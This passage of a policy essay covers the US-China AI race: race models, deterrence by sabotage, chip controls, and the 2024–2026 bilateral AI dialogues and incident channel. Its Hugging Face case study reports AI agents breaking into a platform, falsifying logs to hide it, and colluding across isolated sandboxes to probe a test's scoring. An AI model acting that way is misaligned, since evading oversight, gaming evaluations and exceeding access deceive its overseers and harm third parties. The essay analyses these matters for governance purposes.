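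Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents. That reliance is evidence that AI speeds up research, but it doesn't settle whether the speed-up will outpace the growing difficulty of research. They cite David Thorstad's 2025 article *Against the singularity hypothesis* as perhaps one of the strongest arguments that it won't. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Expert opinion is weak evidence about something that has never happened, but defence officials may still act on it.

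The speed matters as much as the final result. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after recursion begins. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival almost no time to respond.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how fear of a rival's success could lead developers to neglect safety. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random ability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

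Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by dropping its own to just under 0.2. Its AI would then succeed about 20% of the time, so winning is worth about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would undercut it. The leader's safety level is therefore the gap in ability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

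| Leader's advantage in ability | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

A close race between enemies is the most dangerous. To apply this to the United States and China, we can measure the gap in ability as the leader's head start divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If the leader is four months ahead and full precautions would take a year, the gap is about 0.33, and the risk at maximum enmity is 67%. If full precautions would take only three months, the leader can take all of them and still be ahead. So whether a US lead of a few months is safe depends on how long precautions take, and research that speeds up safety work reduces the risk just as a longer lead does.

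Export controls may widen the gap, which makes the race safer, but they may also increase enmity. If the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level (the gap divided by enmity) falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. Controls reduce the risk in this model only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

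What the teams know about each other also matters. If they know nobody's ability, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut costs ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and now has a riskier AI. The two effects balance when s is µ/(2e), again up to a maximum of 1. Using the general formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, the risks of disaster with two teams are:

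| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

A larger µ makes the race safer, because differences in ability then matter more and skimping on precautions gains less. In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. If they know only their own, weak teams skimp on precautions. If they know both, the leader skimps when its rival is close behind. More competitors can also raise the risk. When µ and e are both 1 and teams know nothing about ability, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

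The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests a drawback to the two countries being more open about their progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to compete. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. Information about a rival's precautions might also have a different effect from information about its ability.

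When teams know at least their own ability, the more capable one wins anyway, so cutting safety adds danger without changing the result. An agreement on full precautions would let the same team win with no risk of disaster. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the agreement would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. If e is 1, however, the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it gets 0 with or without the agreement and has no reason to sign unless the leader offers something more.

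These results depend on strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is exactly one winner, that second place is worth no more than last, and that only the winner's precautions count. They also assume that precautions always slow a team down, although a more reliable system might also be more useful. A disaster is equally bad for everyone in the model, and every team feels the same enmity, e, which never exceeds 1. Hendrycks and his co-authors, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which would imply an e above 1. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for estimating how large it is.

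Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related case for racing in 2024, arguing that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could give up part of it to work on safety, as the leader in the model does. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would do this, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also ask why China would wait for the United States to finish instead of attacking first.

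### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to discourage the race by making a bid for dominance likely to fail. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can threaten its rivals, while one that loses control endangers everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the prospect of sabotage may deter anyone from starting it.

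In the version that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, governments would state which activities they would not tolerate, above all recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI. If a rival went ahead, they would respond with increasingly severe sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy targets because data centres are so big and hot that they are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a hostile power could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

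Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. The threat can therefore work even if the victim doesn't know who stopped its project.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that the threat might not deter. Halting a project costs a country about as much as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme in both cases. Suppose success is worth 10 and sabotage stops nine projects in ten. Racing is then worth 1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so a country should race. If each attack also did further damage worth 2, racing would be worth

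0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8

and the threat would work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a country that races regardless, because protecting the project from sabotage would slow it down and reveal the country's intentions. That is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM prevents superintelligence.

MAIM also requires each side to see what the other is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that secrecy would keep China from knowing about an American project. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that unlikely, because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But it is easier to spot a large data centre than to know what runs inside it, and a government that guessed wrong might attack an ordinary commercial project.

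The most serious danger is escalation between two countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over apparently harmless computing, but they don't rule it out if one side could see that the other was pulling decisively ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how this could happen if developers made their systems resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, leaving a rival with only the threat of a missile strike.

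Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. But the security that keeps out foreign saboteurs also keeps out criminals who want to steal a dangerous model, so a project left vulnerable to Beijing could be vulnerable to others too.

Proponents also argue that many of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the worry about poor intelligence, since rivals will spy on and misjudge each other under any policy. It is less convincing on escalation, because a government that has announced it will attack data centres under certain conditions may feel obliged to follow through, even if it would otherwise have waited.

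### Is the race itself a mistake?

A government can share these fears and still be wrong to respond by removing safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that a country must give up oversight of AI to beat its rival the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't dispute that AI affects national security. He examines three assumptions behind deregulation and asks whether it delivers the security its supporters promise.

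One argument for racing is that speed creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that gives up its safeguards to move faster gains only a few months' advantage. Supporters of racing could answer that future leads will last longer than past ones because AI will speed up its own development. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

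Another assumption is that rules slow developers down, but Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where the effects on competitiveness have generally been small. AI could be different, because a three-month testing period matters more when a rival is four months behind. The evidence is stronger for well-designed rules than for rules in general.

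Abiri disputes the last assumption, that getting ahead makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed, first to machine-made propaganda and cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody controls. If each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both will face these dangers without gaining a lasting lead.

Abiri's argument applies mainly to rules on a country's own developers. Chip controls are meant to slow the rival down, so a government could accept his whole argument and still restrict exports, or even tighten domestic rules and export controls at the same time.

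Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, also rejects the premise of the race. He concludes that American actors, many in the technology industry, have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't appear to be racing, at least in public, and that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls suggests it hasn't raced consistently either. They wrote this a month before the November rule tightened the controls again.

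Public statements can't establish what Beijing intends. Xi's call to "win advantages" in AI is compatible with wanting useful products and with wanting military superiority. But Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the belief that China is racing can cause China to race. A Chinese official who hears that the United States intends to win no matter what has a reason to start racing, and American officials would then take China's response as proof that they had been right.

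### What happens when people play out the race

Some researchers simulate the AI race because nobody has seen one reach its end. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

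In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to fund, and it can keep these choices secret. Teams commit before seeing one another's choices, and a facilitator then works out the results. Players move along a fixed technology tree towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Dice help decide whether attacks succeed and whether the final systems are safe.

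In the games, theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Chinese companies usually worked closely with their government, while American companies were more likely to deceive theirs. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and they often defected from those they made. In many games, several teams reached the final technology at the same time, whereas the race model allows only one winner.

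No team delayed its final system because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew a lot about AI risk, and the companies they played often lectured governments about safety. The teams' choices count against Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would pause and use its lead to take precautions.

The games are still weak evidence about what governments would do. The same three facilitators designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. Most of the in-person games took place in Britain and other Western countries, so Westerners usually played the Chinese government. The facilitators report that these players took safety at least as seriously as the American teams did, but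 that may reflect the players' own views. The victory conditions could also have encouraged players to compete in the final turn, when they had no future relationship left to protect.

The facilitators came to favour agreements in which each side promises to leave the other's system of government alone, whoever develops the technology first. In the race model, such a promise would reduce enmity because losing would no longer be as bad as a disaster. The facilitators also ask what would stop the winner from breaking the promise once it had the power to.

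### When models become guarded goods

Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for supporters of an American project to build superintelligence. If spies can steal its models, racing won't produce a lasting lead, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack the project.

A developer can copy a rival model's capabilities by training on its answers, without breaking into the rival's systems. This is called distillation, and the United States has accused Chinese developers of doing it to American models on an industrial scale, which China disputes. Suppose a developer opens 10,000 accounts with a rival and uses each one to ask 200 questions a day. After a month it has 60 million answers to train on, though no single account looks very unusual. The rival has to judge from patterns across accounts whether it is dealing with customers or a competitor.

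The dispute is partly commercial, because the copier avoids much of the work that the original developer paid for. It is also about security, because a copier that wants a model's skill at finding software flaws need not copy its refusals of dangerous requests. If the copier then publishes the new model's parameters, anyone can use that skill without the original safeguards.

Governments and companies can respond by limiting who may use a model. In June 2026, a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most capable models. Such a measure restricts access to the finished model, unlike chip controls, which restrict what a developer needs to build one. Nationality is a crude way to decide who is a threat, because restrictions based on it also affect people from allied countries, including researchers who might find flaws in the model, and a determined copier could work through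 an American intermediary.

Such restrictions make joint safety testing harder, because outside testers need access to a model. Chinese testers can still compare methods on open-weight models, but those models may lack the abilities that most worry both governments.

### Shared dangers and rival ones

A danger is shared if both countries would be safer without it. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist makes a biological weapon, a faulty system accidentally starts a crisis, or AI escapes human control. A danger is rival if it harms one country but gives the other an opportunity, as a secret way into the first country's military networks would. Most of the abilities discussed here create both kinds of danger.

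| Ability | Shared danger | Rival danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Criminals attack banks and hospitals in both countries | One government breaks into the other's networks |
| Designing biological agents | A terrorist starts a pandemic | One government builds a better weapon or defence |
| Advising commanders | A faulty warning leads to an accidental war | One army plans faster than the other |
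| Automating AI research | People lose control of the result | One country gains a lead that the other can't close |

Higher stakes can therefore push governments in more than one direction. Suppose racing alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the risk of a shared disaster by 5. Each country would lose 100 units of value in a disaster and 40 if it lost the race instead of winning it. A country that races alone then gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 from the added risk of disaster, for a net gain of 3. Its rival loses 8 + 5 = 13. If both race, the increases in their chances of winning cancel out, the added risks sum to 10 percentage points, and each loses 0.1 × 100 = 10.

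| Cost of losing the race | Cost of a disaster | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff to the other country | Payoff to each if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 3 | −13 | −10 |
| 80 | 200 | 6 | −26 | −20 |
| 20 | 100 | −1 | −9 | −10 |

If neither races, both get 0. The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one if both stakes double. Each country would then gain twice as much from an agreement, but also twice as much from breaking it. More alarming predictions about AI could therefore lead to both more diplomacy and more racing.

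In the bottom row, the harm from a disaster is the same as in the top row, but the harm from losing the race is only 20. Racing is now the worse choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs much policing. Warnings about disaster can have the same effect if they make governments more afraid of disaster but not more afraid of losing. A government told that AI will give the winner total dominance is likely to conclude that it should race, even if it hears about the risk of extinction in the same speech.

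## What the two governments have agreed directly, and whether the chip dispute stops it

Washington and Beijing have kept talking about the dangers of AI despite competing to lead in it. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their officials or presidents discussed AI at six main meetings, while the United States tightened its chip controls several times. The two governments put little in writing, and their broadest promise rests on one official's account of a conversation.

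| Meeting | What a government put in writing | What rests on officials' remarks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no joint text | Nothing further | No second round for 28 months |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further | No published way to check it |
| Busan, October 2025 | A trade truce, with AI only as a possible field of cooperation | Nvidia's best chips stay off limits | No AI talks until the next year |
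| Beijing, May 2026 | China confirmed plans for a dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals | Talks in September |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Chip controls stayed out of the AI proposal | Plans for a November round |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Human involvement in major military action | No published rules |

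### From Geneva to Busan

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met briefly in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence* describes the meeting as an opportunity to share perspectives. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, but neither side intended to settle the other's complaint there.

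Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists an earlier article reporting that the two governments had agreed to a second round of talks. That round did not take place under Biden, and neither side fully explained why. They probably wanted different agendas, since the Americans mainly wanted to discuss technical risks and the Chinese also wanted to discuss the chip controls. The US election then intervened, and Trump spent much of 2025 in a tariff dispute with China.

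More capable models revived interest in the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledged that the sceptics included former US officials but thought Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing. The American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's report on Shenzhen, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, recalls it as a precedent. The agreement required little trust because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision, whatever the other did. It was also narrow, since a president could still order a launch because faulty software warned of incoming missiles, and a human would still have made the decision.

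Arms-control talks would have been the natural place to discuss such warning systems, but China had suspended them in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, according to China's account. The agreement they announced covered trade, minerals and export controls but set up no talks on AI.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

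Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following Tuesday, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. This confirmed what Treasury Secretary Bessent had already said.

Bessent and Guo described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, while Guo said the countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identifies misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared worry. But unlike a dialogue about terrorists, one that also covers development gives China an opening to complain about export controls.

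The dialogue began during a wider thaw. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington had eased some chip controls and Beijing had suspended some mineral controls, and thought that new institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities were among the summit's deeper achievements. Fudan University likewise credited the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

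At the time, Bessent had little to do with chip licences. Lawder reports that Bessent said he knew nothing about new approvals of Nvidia's H200. By November, his department was helping to write a chip rule.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

The May agreement led to a meeting four months later, which Quartz (2026) described in advance as the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. On 20 September in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

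The conversation took place during trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held the "first" AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry was apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. This arrangement puts senior officials who already meet regularly in charge of the dialogue, but it also makes the people who bargain over tariffs and minerals responsible for AI safety.

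Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel in Washington a few days later. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement |
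|---|---|---|
| The talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| The alert line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The two texts use different names for the technology, but they are otherwise so alike that there is little doubt about what the governments agreed to create. The White House said in its fact sheet that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" in its account of the same agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, was still using "AI" in its report on the Shenzhen meeting.

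The Trump administration applies "super intelligence" to all AI, while researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. If a fairly ordinary AI agent damaged a power station, an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that no superintelligence was involved. A written definition of an incident would prevent that argument, whatever each side called the technology.

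After agreeing to the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

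VOA reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's account mentions human control but not armed forces. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (wording from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). This was Xi's recommendation to Trump, which is weaker evidence of an agreement than a statement that "the two sides agreed".

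Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Trump said on the same day that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", and he later spoke of working together on moderate safety regulations (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Those remarks support the claim that the presidents discussed limits on AI, but they don't confirm the military limit. The White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement before Frudd's article appeared.

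Even Bessent's own words could describe different commitments. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to strike, while a rule for "major military actions" might require only that a general approve the campaign. If a commander authorises an operation and software then selects 400 targets over two days, a human has approved the operation but not chosen the targets, and it is unclear whether that would be enough. Centrum.cz raises the same question, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

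Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser interpretation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. According to Frudd, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Liao argues that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make.

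The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it, so a Chinese officer can look up what Xi accepted in Lima. For Shenzhen, the officer has only a general phrase about human control and an American's television interview.

### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

As of early December, neither the November round nor any result from it has been confirmed. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. Three days before that date, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the plan.

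Trump and Xi's conversation could count as the promised exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and VOA had expected the next round during or around the summit. But they talked for only an hour and also discussed trade and Taiwan, which hardly left enough time to settle how an alert system should operate.

Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such details. One person involved told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November. According to the post, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides could start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk. They would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government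 that fails to report.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expected less, telling VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri, whose case against deregulation appears above, proposed instead discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to domestic law, and Washington has so far left pre-release testing voluntary.

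### How an incident channel would work

An alert would usually begin inside a company, because developers are the first to see what their models do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington could promise to warn Beijing about an accident but not learn of it until the press reported it.

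The governments would then need a threshold for sharing a report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose agents break into 200 sites in a year and two of the break-ins cause serious harm. Triolo's trigger would produce 200 alerts, and officials might stop reading them carefully. Chan's would produce two, but they might arrive after the harm was done.

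Someone must also be on duty to receive the message. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American offices or pairs of offices with some role in governing frontier AI, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency. None is clearly in charge of testing models or reducing risks with China. At least eight bodies share the work in Beijing. Bessent and He Lifeng can lead negotiations, but neither can be on call at night to judge whether a log file looks suspicious.

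Triolo therefore suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. These staff could handle routine incidents themselves. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

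The receiver also has to know that a message is genuine. Otherwise, a criminal who convincingly imitated an official's voice could start the crisis the channel is meant to prevent. The two desks could exchange cryptographic keys in advance, sign every message with them, and send regular test messages to check that the system works.

A valid signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A government that had ordered a cyberattack might falsely claim that its agents had escaped by accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If Washington would send the same apology in both cases, Beijing should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 50% after receiving it.

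Details that help the victim stop the attack are more convincing, because a real attacker would rarely give them away. Say that Washington would hand over a working list of the hijacked accounts in 80% of accidents but in only 10% of deliberate attacks. After Beijing receives the list, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

A more detailed alert is easier for the other side to believe, but a full account of how an agent broke in may also teach a rival how to do it again. The governments could agree to share the times, the affected accounts and the steps that stop the attack, while keeping the model and its method secret. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

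Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents and criminal attacks, which both governments may want to stop, but neither government would use it to disclose its own espionage.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face described above and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

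According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. Both companies are American, so the case didn't involve Beijing. But suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform in China and the incident channel had existed.

| Stage | What should happen | What could go wrong |
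|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | OpenAI warns the US government | OpenAI doesn't identify its agents for nine days |
| Threshold | Washington decides to alert Beijing | The break-in meets Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's |
| Contact point | A US office sends the alert | Several agencies have a claim to the job |
| Authentication | Beijing confirms that Washington sent it | Beijing still doubts that it was an accident |
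| Secrets | Washington explains how to stop the agents | The explanation reveals what an unreleased model can do |

The first stage is the most serious weakness. A strict rule requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would have produced an alert on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. By then, Chinese investigators might have traced hundreds of coordinated intruders to American computers and found that someone had tampered with the logs. They would have had reason to suspect an intelligence agency.

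The channel would work better if the victim could also use it to ask questions. Beijing could have asked on 12 July whether Washington recognised the attack. If Washington had answered honestly, it would have said it didn't know, which would have done little to reassure anyone. But the question might have prompted American officials to call the large AI companies, and OpenAI might have checked its test systems a week earlier.

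Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, makes a similar point. If AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. An alert line lets the two governments talk, but a government that denied ordering the attack would also need evidence to support its denial.

VOA reports a cross-border case in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. Australia is a US ally, so its officials had less reason to suspect a hostile operation than Chinese officials would have had after a similar breach.

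### Military hotlines

The line between the American and Chinese armed forces has a poor record, and it is a closer precedent for the incident channel than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Some commentators have compared the channel to the red telephone, according to Berkowitz.

Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. In February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and his Chinese counterpart declined. The two countries agreed to reopen the hotline that November but made only limited use of it.

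They have since tried again, and their defence chiefs agreed in October 2025 to set up military communication channels. In August 2026, the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, held their first in-person talks in two years. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, so the meeting is evidence of renewed contact but not of a working communication channel.

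A military hotline fails if nobody answers it, and Beijing may see an advantage in not answering, because an American captain who can't count on a quick explanation has more reason to keep away from China's coast. In an AI incident such as an attack on a hospital, the targeted country wants to answer, because the caller may know how to stop the attack. The caller is more likely to hesitate, since the warning could embarrass a leading company, reveal a secret or invite a demand for compensation.

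The AI channel might stay open more easily than the military one, but the two governments might still send too few warnings through it. For a crisis over Taiwan, the military channel's record is a better guide to what would happen. Beijing might close the AI channel as part of a general protest, even if keeping it open would help protect China's own networks.

### Testing whether disputes stop cooperation

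The chip dispute would be blocking cooperation if China cancelled safety talks whenever the United States tightened chip controls, or refused to resume the talks without a concession. November 2026 provides a test, because the United States tightened controls three days before the presidents met.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November | A new bilateral Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video |
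| 16 November | Washington releases the rule restricting remote access to chips |
| 17 November | China's Commerce Ministry protests and threatens countermeasures |
| 18 November | Xi welcomes Trump at Shenzhen airport |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect and the presidents meet |
| 23–24 November | Agricultural officials from both countries meet in Beijing |
| 24 November | China extends the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States |
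| 27 November | Reported date for the AI dialogue |

HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting did not mention chips. Xi did say the two sides should manage disagreements they could not immediately resolve and keep them from escalating, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets as a reference to the new rule. In the same readout, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI.

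Trade officials also kept talking. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the farm talks in Beijing produced no specific commitments, though the delegations agreed to keep in contact. A more direct test would be whether the AI dialogue met on 27 November, eleven days after the chip rule. If it didn't, the rule is one possible reason, but a crowded calendar or unfinished preparations could also explain it.

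Earlier disputes show a similar pattern, at least among the better-known cases.

| US action or incident | What happened to talks |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Xi met Biden in Bali about five weeks later, and the two countries resumed climate talks |
| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | Officials held arms-control talks in early November, and the presidents agreed to AI talks that month |
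| Higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors, 14 May 2024 | The Geneva talks on AI went ahead the same day |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The presidents met three days later |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cut military contacts and suspended talks on climate and drugs, among other subjects |
| Balloon shot down, February 2023 | China's defence minister declined a call |
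| Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China suspended arms-control talks |

China has tended to respond to chip controls with economic measures, such as limits on mineral exports, and to disputes over Taiwan by ending talks. Both responses make sense as bargaining, because mineral limits hurt the industries that want chips, while closing a military or diplomatic channel signals that the dispute is about sovereignty.

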